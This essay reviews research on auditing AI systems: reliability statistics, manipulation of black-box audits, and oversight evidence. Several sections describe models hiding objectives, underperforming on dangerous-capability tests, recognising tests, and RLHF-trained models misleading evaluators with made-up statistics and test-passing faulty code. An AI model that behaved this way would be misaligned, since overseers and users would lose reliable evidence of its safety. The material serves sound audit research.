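In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. As Durán recounts, they had more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. This means that if someone picked one person at random from each group, the network would give the "criminal" the higher score 95.4 percent of the time. (Durán reads the figure as 95 percent of faces classified correctly, but that is a different quantity and depends on the score at which the network starts calling people criminals.)

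Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about as good as guessing. This is decent evidence that the two groups of photos differed in some way the network could detect, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán argues that the network's accuracy did not justify its outputs. Developers can tune a network's settings until its accuracy is high, he writes, and Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions while being wrong about how the planets move. His main reason is that criminality is a social and legal category. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and explanations of crime draw on psychology and economic conditions, none of which were part of the network. Sorting the photos correctly by label is therefore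 not enough to justify believing that a particular person is a criminal.

The comparison with Ptolemy is a good reason to reject Wu and Zhang's "law", since a false theory can predict well, but it doesn't show that a prediction needs a good theory behind it to be justified. Someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month could reasonably have relied on Ptolemy's tables. If accuracy never justified a prediction without a good theory, computational reliabilism would lose most of its appeal.

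A reliabilist can object more simply that the face classifier's record comes from the wrong population. About 39 percent of the people in the photos were convicted or wanted. Suppose police used the network on 10,000 people, 100 of them offenders, with a threshold that flags 90 percent of offenders and 10 percent of everyone else (an AUC of 0.954 allows this). The network would flag 90 offenders and 990 other people. An officer who believed the flags would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve, so this way of forming beliefs isn't reliable. Even this is a favourable estimate, because it assumes the network would perform as well on photos from other sources.

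Durán argues that looking inside the network would not have helped, because its internal functions produced the outputs and using them to justify those outputs would be circular. In a footnote, however, he allows that a defender of explanation methods could argue that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime, and that such methods could in principle provide grounds for justification. His own indicators also require some inspection, since an auditor can't judge how well a system incorporates scientific concepts without finding out what its makers put into it.

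The face classifier needs fairly little of this inspection. An auditor needs to know where the photos came from and what the labels recorded, which requires only outside-the-box access and no step-by-step verification. Inspection is harder when the network forms its own concepts in training, because no document records them. But Durán imagines a version of BenevolentAI with no medical theory built in, and says that its proposals could still be credible after clinical trials and assessment against existing knowledge. So better outcome testing can make up for a system's lack of connection to theory, as long as the tests are independent of the data used to train it.

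### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys later attacked reliabilism itself. In a 2020 talk he argued that a single egregious error can be enough reason to withdraw trust from a system, even when such errors are too rare to change the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes the objection seriously and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

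Durán's reply begins with a distinction between bad luck and systematic faults. If someone runs the algorithm again under similar conditions and gets the same serious error, luck is an unlikely explanation. The next task is to find out which reliability indicator failed:

- An indicator can become inadequate when conditions change. A face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people start wearing masks, and its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers fix the system.
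- An indicator can be incorrect, like accuracy in the case of the "criminal" faces. Users should replace it when a better one is available.
- An indicator can be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán's remedy is for experts to review critical cases and overrule the system where necessary.

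Rerunning the algorithm is a poor test for language models because their answers vary between runs. If a flaw in training causes a dangerous answer in 2 percent of runs, a second run probably won't produce it, and Durán's rule would then not reveal a systematic fault. A reviewer of his article pointed out that some failures, such as Ariane 5's, can't sensibly be repeated. Durán answers that Ariane 5 is better understood as a case of an incorrect indicator.

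All of these remedies also depend on someone noticing an error first. They can help a hospital decide whether to keep using a system after a bad failure, but they give it little assurance beforehand that no such failure will happen. Durán asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty, which no theory of knowledge can provide. That is a fair reply if the claim is that a system performs well on average, but an auditor who has to support a claim about rare, serious failures needs a different kind of evidence.

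### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong thing, because the process that ends in a belief includes the person who reads the output. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a new user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

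Schmidt and Blatt's main case is KIARA, a research project developing robots to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. One function maps radiation levels. It is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory could misread the map, and gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays. Testing the map against known sources would measure what Schmidt and Blatt call computer reliability. An auditor would also have to test officers using the map to find out whether they form true beliefs from it. Similarly, a hospital's system could classify 95 percent of X-rays correctly and still mislead doctors who trust it on the other 5 percent.

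Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how often a reliable process has to be right. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and draw on a philosophical debate about whether practical consequences affect what a person knows. In a standard example, someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then instead of queuing on Friday. Most people would probably say this person knows the bank will be open if a late deposit means a small fine, but they may say the person should check first if it means disaster.

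An auditor doesn't have to settle whether knowledge depends on the stakes, an idea many philosophers reject, because the threshold for acting on an output rises with the stakes either way. Let p be the probability that a room is safe when the robot's map shows it as safe, L the harm of entering an unsafe room, and D the loss from staying out of a safe one. Entering is worthwhile only if pD > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + D). So p must exceed 0.9 if entering an unsafe room is nine times as bad as staying out of a safe one, and 0.999 if it is 999 times as bad.

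Most users can't assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a document that Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt cite a 2024 critique by Alvarado, who argues that people need some knowledge of a system's inner workings to understand what kinds of error it could make. They conclude that reliabilism still needs some transparency. But they require far less than step-by-step verification, and an auditor with outside-the-box access could probably get the information they ask for.

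### The comparison with human experts

Patients let surgeons operate on them without knowing what happens in the surgeons' brains, and medicine uses some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether there is a double standard in how much transparency people expect from algorithms and from humans. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites them as arguing that people can demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Konrad and colleagues add that society doesn't trust surgeons blindly. It requires training, exams and supervised practice, and surgeons can be sued or lose their licences. Konrad and colleagues want similar institutions for AI systems, and they stress that their comparison is with these institutions, not with the surgeon's mind.

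The comparison with surgeons works well against the view that nobody should use a system without understanding its mechanism, but it is a weaker reason to trust a system that has passed an exam. Exams for surgeons test a small sample of their work, and examiners have long experience of which human abilities go together. Abilities in AI systems can go together differently. Konrad and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models could recognise letters but often failed to count them. They also cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI did better on many tasks than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem beyond the AI's abilities. Newer models may have overcome these weaknesses, but a good result on one task is still a poor guide to performance on a similar, untested task.

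A surgeon's blind spot affects that surgeon's patients, whereas thousands of hospitals might use copies of one AI model and make the same mistake on the same day. Surgeons have a reason to be careful because they can lose their licence, but for an AI system this kind of threat has to be directed at the company that runs it. Colleagues can also ask a surgeon to explain a decision, though this difference may be smaller than it looks, since people's accounts of their own thinking are often wrong too.

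Medical boards license surgeons even though they can't prove that a surgeon has no secret wish to harm patients. Society accepts this risk partly because such surgeons are very rare and each can treat only so many patients. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, so the analogy with licensing gives little support to a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

### Licensing a use without opening the model

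In May 2026 two position papers drew nearly opposite lessons from this problem. Konrad and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about a model's internal computation, is useful but should not decide whether an organisation may use an AI system. They call the demand that it should the open-box fallacy. In their view an authority should approve a specific use, such as sorting urgent from routine scans at a named hospital, and not a model in general. They propose a standard called Verification Coverage, with six components:

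| Component | What there should be evidence of |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose |
| Verifier strength | A way to check outputs, by formal proof, observation or institutional review |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and changes after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named party who is responsible |
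| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal |
| Revocation readiness | Limits set in advance for restricting or withdrawing the system, and a named person who decides |

Each component of a deployment d gets a score v of 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The weakest component determines the result:

VC<sub>min</sub>(d) = min(v<sub>1</sub>(d), …, v<sub>6</sub>(d))

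An insurer whose claims system had everything except an appeal process would average 0.83 but have a minimum of 0, and the authority would withhold approval. Konrad and colleagues chose to use the minimum because a strong score on one component doesn't make up for the lack of another. Patients gain little from an excellent monitoring plan if nobody has the power to switch the system off. A minimum of 1 only makes a deployment eligible for approval, and the authority can still refuse.

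Konrad and colleagues rated current arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and every field got at least one low rating. For medicine, it was monitoring. They describe the ratings as an illustration, not a measurement. If "low" counts as 0, meeting the existing requirements in any of these fields would not be enough for approval under the rule. They don't say whether "medium" counts as 0 or 1, which would decide many real cases.

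Konrad and colleagues answer seven objections to their standard. One is that general-purpose models have too many uses to approve one by one. They reply that training a model for every purpose doesn't give anyone permission to use it for every purpose. They concede that freely downloadable models are harder to control, but argue that whoever builds one into a medical or lending product can still be responsible for it. Under the standard, a system whose outputs can't be checked scores low on verifier strength and may only support a human who remains accountable. They think internal audits are necessary but incomplete, because an audit need not give a rejected applicant any way to appeal. They argue that the weakest-component rule makes the standard more than a copy of existing frameworks, and they would always publish all six scores to guard against false precision.

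The remaining objection is that only interpretability can detect deceptive objectives inside a model. They concede much of this, agreeing that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of such objectives and is necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. They reply that detecting a problem doesn't fix it, and cite a clinical experiment in which a model's internal activity contained hazard information that its answers often failed to reflect. This is a good reason not to treat inspection as sufficient, but it has little bearing on whether an auditor can do without it.

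### Claims that behaviour may be unable to support

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that outcome tests are often enough to show that a model has a capability, or to set limits on bias. They object to using such tests to show that something is absent, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce exactly the same results as one with no hidden objective.

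They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the measurements don't support the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. They also compare the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents seem to assume with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and call the difference the audit gap. Each of the seven documents they examine most closely has this gap for at least one claim. The comparison depends on their judgement of what each text implies, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

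They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence. A probe should predict from the model's activity whether a prompt calls for refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95. Intervening on the parts of the network thought to cause refusals should reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Comparing the model before and after safety training should show that the mechanism emerged during that training. An outside verifier would repeat these tests in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if unfavourable.

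Seth and Sankarapu reply to several opposing views. Some people think better behavioural tests are enough when combined with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, as in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nothing comparable exists yet for advanced AI. Others consider interpretability too immature, and they reply that the pilot is voluntary for this reason. To those who say the real problem is access, they reply that evaluators now get access mostly to behaviour. Supporters of AI control prefer safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu consider this useful but think it answers a different question, because it limits the risk only as long as the safeguards hold.

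The pilot's proponents think the strongest objection is that the pilot could replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile internal evidence. A probe can give reproducible results without detecting what its designers think it detects. The proponents hope that agreement among three different methods will reduce this risk. If it doesn't, they say, governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims.

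Another weakness of the pilot is that it covers only claims a verifier can score on a set of test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses certain requests. The claim that motivated the paper, that a model has no hidden objective, cannot be scored this way. A successful pilot would strengthen the evidence about refusals, which behavioural tests can already help assess, but would add little evidence about hidden objectives.

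The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Neither treats interpretability as sufficient, and both accept that behavioural tests are poor evidence about hidden objectives. They differ partly because Konrad and colleagues assess a particular use of a model, while Seth and Sankarapu assess the model itself. Concentrating on the use seems reasonable when a system sorts scans and a doctor checks each result, since the doctor can catch many errors whatever caused them. But a hidden objective would be present in every use of the model, and none of the six components requires anyone to look for one. Under their rule, Konrad and colleagues could treat this as a failure of verifier strength and refuse to approve autonomous use, but that would probably block many of the AI agents that companies most want to deploy.

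Seth and Sankarapu name results that would change their minds within two or three years. One is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. Another is that internal evidence is no better than good behavioural tests at telling a well-aligned model from one that hides its misalignment.

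## What a finite number of tests can show

Whether behavioural tests are enough depends partly on how many an auditor can run. Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 claims through an insurer's system, and it decides all of them correctly. The system's failure rate is probably low but not necessarily zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate consistent with this result.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen claim. It gets one claim right with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By the usual convention, the auditor rules out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95 percent upper limit, which solves

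(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a system with 10 million uses a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10,000 |
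| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but these tests can't show that. The 95 percent describes the method rather than the particular system, meaning that an auditor who always uses the rule will set the limit too low at most 5 percent of the time. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent.

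For a claim about average performance, 3,000 tests are usually enough. Claims about a particular group need more care because only the tests from that group count. If only 60 of the 3,000 claimants are over 85 and the system makes no errors on them, its failure rate for that group could still be 5 percent.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone audited language models. The requirement they quoted most often for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the requirement reasonable but argued that nobody had a way to show that complex software met it.

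Their calculation starts from an observer who has no useful prior belief about how often a program fails. If the program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, a system therefore has an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years. The same formula works with claims instead of hours. After 3,000 clean claims, the insurer's system would have an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 and a 0.03 percent chance of getting through the next 10 million.

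An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more. One possible reason, which Littlewood and Strigini considered, is the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof can also help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

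Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also found an exception that matters for AI. A flight controller handles around ten inputs per second, so a strict failure limit per flight means an extremely strict limit per input. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. An insurer's system is closer to this case, since an auditor can run a year's claims through many copies of it overnight.

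The difficulty is then deciding whether each answer was right. Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in a million answers, and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one. Checking three million answers would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

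### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A language model can answer the same request safely a thousand times and then harmfully once, so testing each prompt with a single answer may not reveal much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

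An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and with this many answers even a very low error rate can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced harm at least once because of these errors alone. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

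Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a technique called importance sampling. They steered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers often, then corrected for the change. The estimated probability of harm, from k answers x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub> by the unsafe version, is

(1/k) Σ h(x<sub>i</sub>) p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

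Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the unsafe version. In 500 tries, the unsafe version will produce it about 250 times. Each occurrence counts as p/q, or 0.0002, so the average over all 500 tries is about 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably not have produced it once in 500 tries.

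This method needs access to the model's internals, even though the claim being tested is only about behaviour. An auditor with that access can therefore do outcome testing with much less work. But the estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous prompt in a large set from a much smaller one. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 expected in use, the method goes like this:

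1. For each test prompt, estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed, and convert this back to a probability.

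The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values roughly follow this pattern, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86 percent of the forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000 deployment prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

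Developers can use forecasts like these to anticipate a failure that hasn't happened yet, which they can't do with the rule of three. The forecasts are a weaker basis for declaring a system safe. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model of software failures that works at moderate failure rates would also work at extremely low ones. Nobody can check Jones and colleagues' line against a billion prompts before release, as they could against 90,000. Their simulated attackers also didn't adapt their requests to the model's replies, whereas real ones would.

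### How the assumptions fail

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a random sample of real use. Suppose 2 percent of an insurer's claims come from a new type of policy that the test set leaves out. The system could wrongly refuse all of them, for an overall failure rate of 2 percent, and still pass 3,000 tests. More tests on the old policy types wouldn't reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Hospitals have the same problem when their patient population changes.

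The tests must also be independent. Auditors of language models often write a few prompt templates and vary the names or details. If 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and all versions of a template pass or fail together, the auditor effectively has 100 tests and a limit of 3 percent. In practice, versions of a template probably share a result only some of the time, so the limit lies between 0.1 and 3 percent.

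Independence matters for safeguards too. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, and a second system that checks it misses one error in 1,000, the pair will fail once in a million cases only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two language models trained on much the same text would probably have this problem as well.

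Tests of one version of a system are only indirect evidence about the next. Developers usually fix the failures they find, and a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini thought developers could gain confidence in a fix only by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. They also found that fixing gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults turn up first. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Retraining a neural network to remove one fault may alter unrelated behaviour, so an auditor has a good reason to restart the test count from zero.

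Finally, the scorer has to recognise failures. If the scorer catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it. That is tolerable if the misses are random, but often they are systematic. A scorer who doesn't know about a dangerous drug interaction will miss it every time, so a run with no recorded failures puts no limit on the rate of that kind of error.

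### The burden of proof

Every audit risks failing a good system or passing a bad one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes the trade-off between these errors explicit. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only when the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the burden of proof is on the auditor, and the company benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to prove otherwise, which gives it a reason to provide evidence.

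The auditor's initial presumption can matter more than any detail of the statistics. Suppose a vendor promises at most one failure per 1,000 claims, and the auditor presumes that this is true and runs 100 tests. A system with exactly that failure rate has nearly a 10 percent chance of failing at least once. An auditor who wants to reject such systems no more than 5 percent of the time therefore has to allow one failure. A system with ten times the promised failure rate will then pass 74 percent of the time.

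Under the opposite presumption, the vendor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the bad system has almost no chance of passing. But a system ten times better than promised, with one failure per 10,000 claims, would fail the audit 26 percent of the time. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The auditor can lower the producer's risk with a longer test. With 6,300 claims and two failures allowed, the audit rejects the good system only about 3 percent of the time, and a system that barely breaks the promise still has a 5 percent chance of passing.

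Cen and Alur stress that a test can reject the presumption it starts from but can never confirm it with statistical significance. An auditor who presumes compliance and reports "no significant difference between men and women" may have had too few applicants to detect one. New York City's rules on hiring software require statistically significant audits without specifying which presumption to test, so their meaning is unclear.

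Repeated audits give a bad system more chances to pass. If an audit passes a bad system 5 percent of the time, and the company can retake the audit 20 times with new cases, the system has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the system has been audited before.

This framework also covers a standard that allows no failures on any input, since the auditor can define compliance by the worst case instead of the average. But if the auditor presumes non-compliance, no random sample can overturn that presumption, because the worst case may be among the untested inputs.

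### When the company knows the test

Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box audits is that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The guarantee holds only if the company gives auditors the same system as everyone else and hasn't adapted it to the test. They list protection against manipulation as a problem for later work.

A system can pass a known, fixed test without having the property the test measures, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a system, each of which fails on 3 percent of real cases, and runs them all on the same 100 test cases. Any one version has about a 5 percent chance of passing every case, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62 percent. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the rule of three no longer applies, because the developer used the test to choose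 the system.

Deliberate manipulation requires surprisingly few changes. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, analysed audits of demographic parity, which requires two groups to have similar selection rates. Let d be the true difference between the rates, ε the largest difference that the auditor accepts, and n<sub>min</sub> the number of test cases from the smaller group. To pass, a company has to change at least

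(|d| − ε) n<sub>min</sub>

answers, rounded up. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, it can hide one percentage point of excess difference by changing two answers. If the smaller group has only 50 cases, one is enough.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, and deleted the scam advertisements those searches turned up. The regulators then found fewer scams, but their results no longer represented what ordinary users saw.

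### What manipulation-resistant audits can prove

An auditor who sees only the answers that the company chooses to send can't detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness standard, because a fair system could have given exactly the same answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves this and therefore recommends a second source of answers, even an imperfect one.

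*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) gives the company less freedom and still reaches a discouraging result. It assumes that the company answers honestly during the audit and may change its model afterwards, provided the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor wants an accurate estimate of the difference between groups, and assurance that no permitted change of model could alter that difference by more than a small amount.

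One paper proves that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions protects the auditor better than random sampling, because one answer from such a model doesn't restrict its other answers. Random sampling doesn't give much protection either. If the auditor tested 400 of 100,000 applicants, the company could switch to a model that gives the same 400 answers and treats the other 99,600 applicants in any way. With simpler models, some answers limit others, so choosing the questions carefully can help. Because the models that companies commonly use are very flexible, the paper recommends that regulators get more than black-box access.

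Several defences give the auditor something the company can't predict. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who know roughly which models would be reasonable for the task, for example because they have trained their own on public data. They can then suspect answers that no reasonable model would give. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues point out that this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

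Auditors can also include canaries, test cases for which they already know the system's ordinary answer, perhaps from using the public service as a customer. If the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

With two changes among 400 answers and 20 canaries that the company never recognises, the chance that a canary exposes the company is only about 10 percent. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues therefore want the company to answer a much larger set of cases, while the auditor uses a secret subset. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor read the chosen answers without revealing which ones they are. An extension of it can stop the company from changing its answers once the audit begins. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues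 prove that the company would then have to falsify many more answers to hide the same unfairness, which makes a canary more likely to expose the company.

The protocol still needs canaries that reflect what ordinary users get, and a regulator that can compel the company to take part. Other researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These offer strong guarantees, but they also need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computation. All of these methods also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with auditors who collude with the company by having several auditors compare their reports over many rounds.

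Most of these results concern demographic parity in systems that give yes-or-no answers. This property is convenient to audit because it is a difference between two rates and needs no ground truth. Harm is harder to measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) considers recommender systems, where two versions of a post can do the same harm but get different scores from the auditor's measure. A platform can then improve its score without reducing harm by replacing one version with the other. The paper gives conditions under which a certificate holds whatever the platform does, provided the auditor states in advance which items count as equivalent. Its experiments use synthetic data, and it does not claim that the method is ready for audits under European or British law.

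### Models that can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if the company does nothing to influence the result, so the first thing to measure is whether the model can tell tests from real use. Konrad and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues asked models and people to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

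This measures whether a model can recognise tests, not whether it behaves differently when it does. Konrad and colleagues also cite work showing that people can prompt or train language models to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere, so it is at least possible for a model to both recognise tests and change its behaviour on them.

A model's imperfect ability to recognise tests may weaken the evidence from them less than it first appears. Suppose a model never fails in conversations it classifies as tests, and fails at some unknown rate in the rest. With an AUC of 0.83, it could classify half of all tests and 10 percent of real conversations as tests. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only the 1,500 it did not classify as tests are informative, so the upper limit on the unknown rate is 0.2 percent. That rate applies to 90 percent of real conversations,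 so the limit on failures in real use is 0.18 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that never classifies a conversation as a test. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no limit on its failure rate in real use.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the model is equally likely to suspect every kind of test. Tests for the most serious misconduct tend to involve dramatic situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, so the model may recognise them most easily. An auditor could then have many informative tests for rudeness but almost none for sabotage.

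Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, and later ones may recognise tests more easily. The 2026 figures from Anthropic's Petri can't show whether this is so, because they count only the suspicions that Claude models wrote down. To adjust the rule of three for a current model, an auditor would need to know how often the model suspects a test, including when it doesn't say so, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

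## Whether a plausible answer indicates sound reasoning

An auditor can measure a failure rate only if someone recognises the failures. Where no answer key exists, the auditor has to rely on reviewers who read an output and decide whether it seems right. Reviewers may judge only the conclusion or also work through the reasoning the system wrote out. Most experiments on how well this works use mathematics, programming or reading comprehension, because researchers can check the reviewers' judgements in those subjects.

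### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

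In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

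Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent. It rose from 47 to 70 percent with a second, more general reward signal, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

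The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. This last result follows partly from the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for what people check. When they rewarded correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

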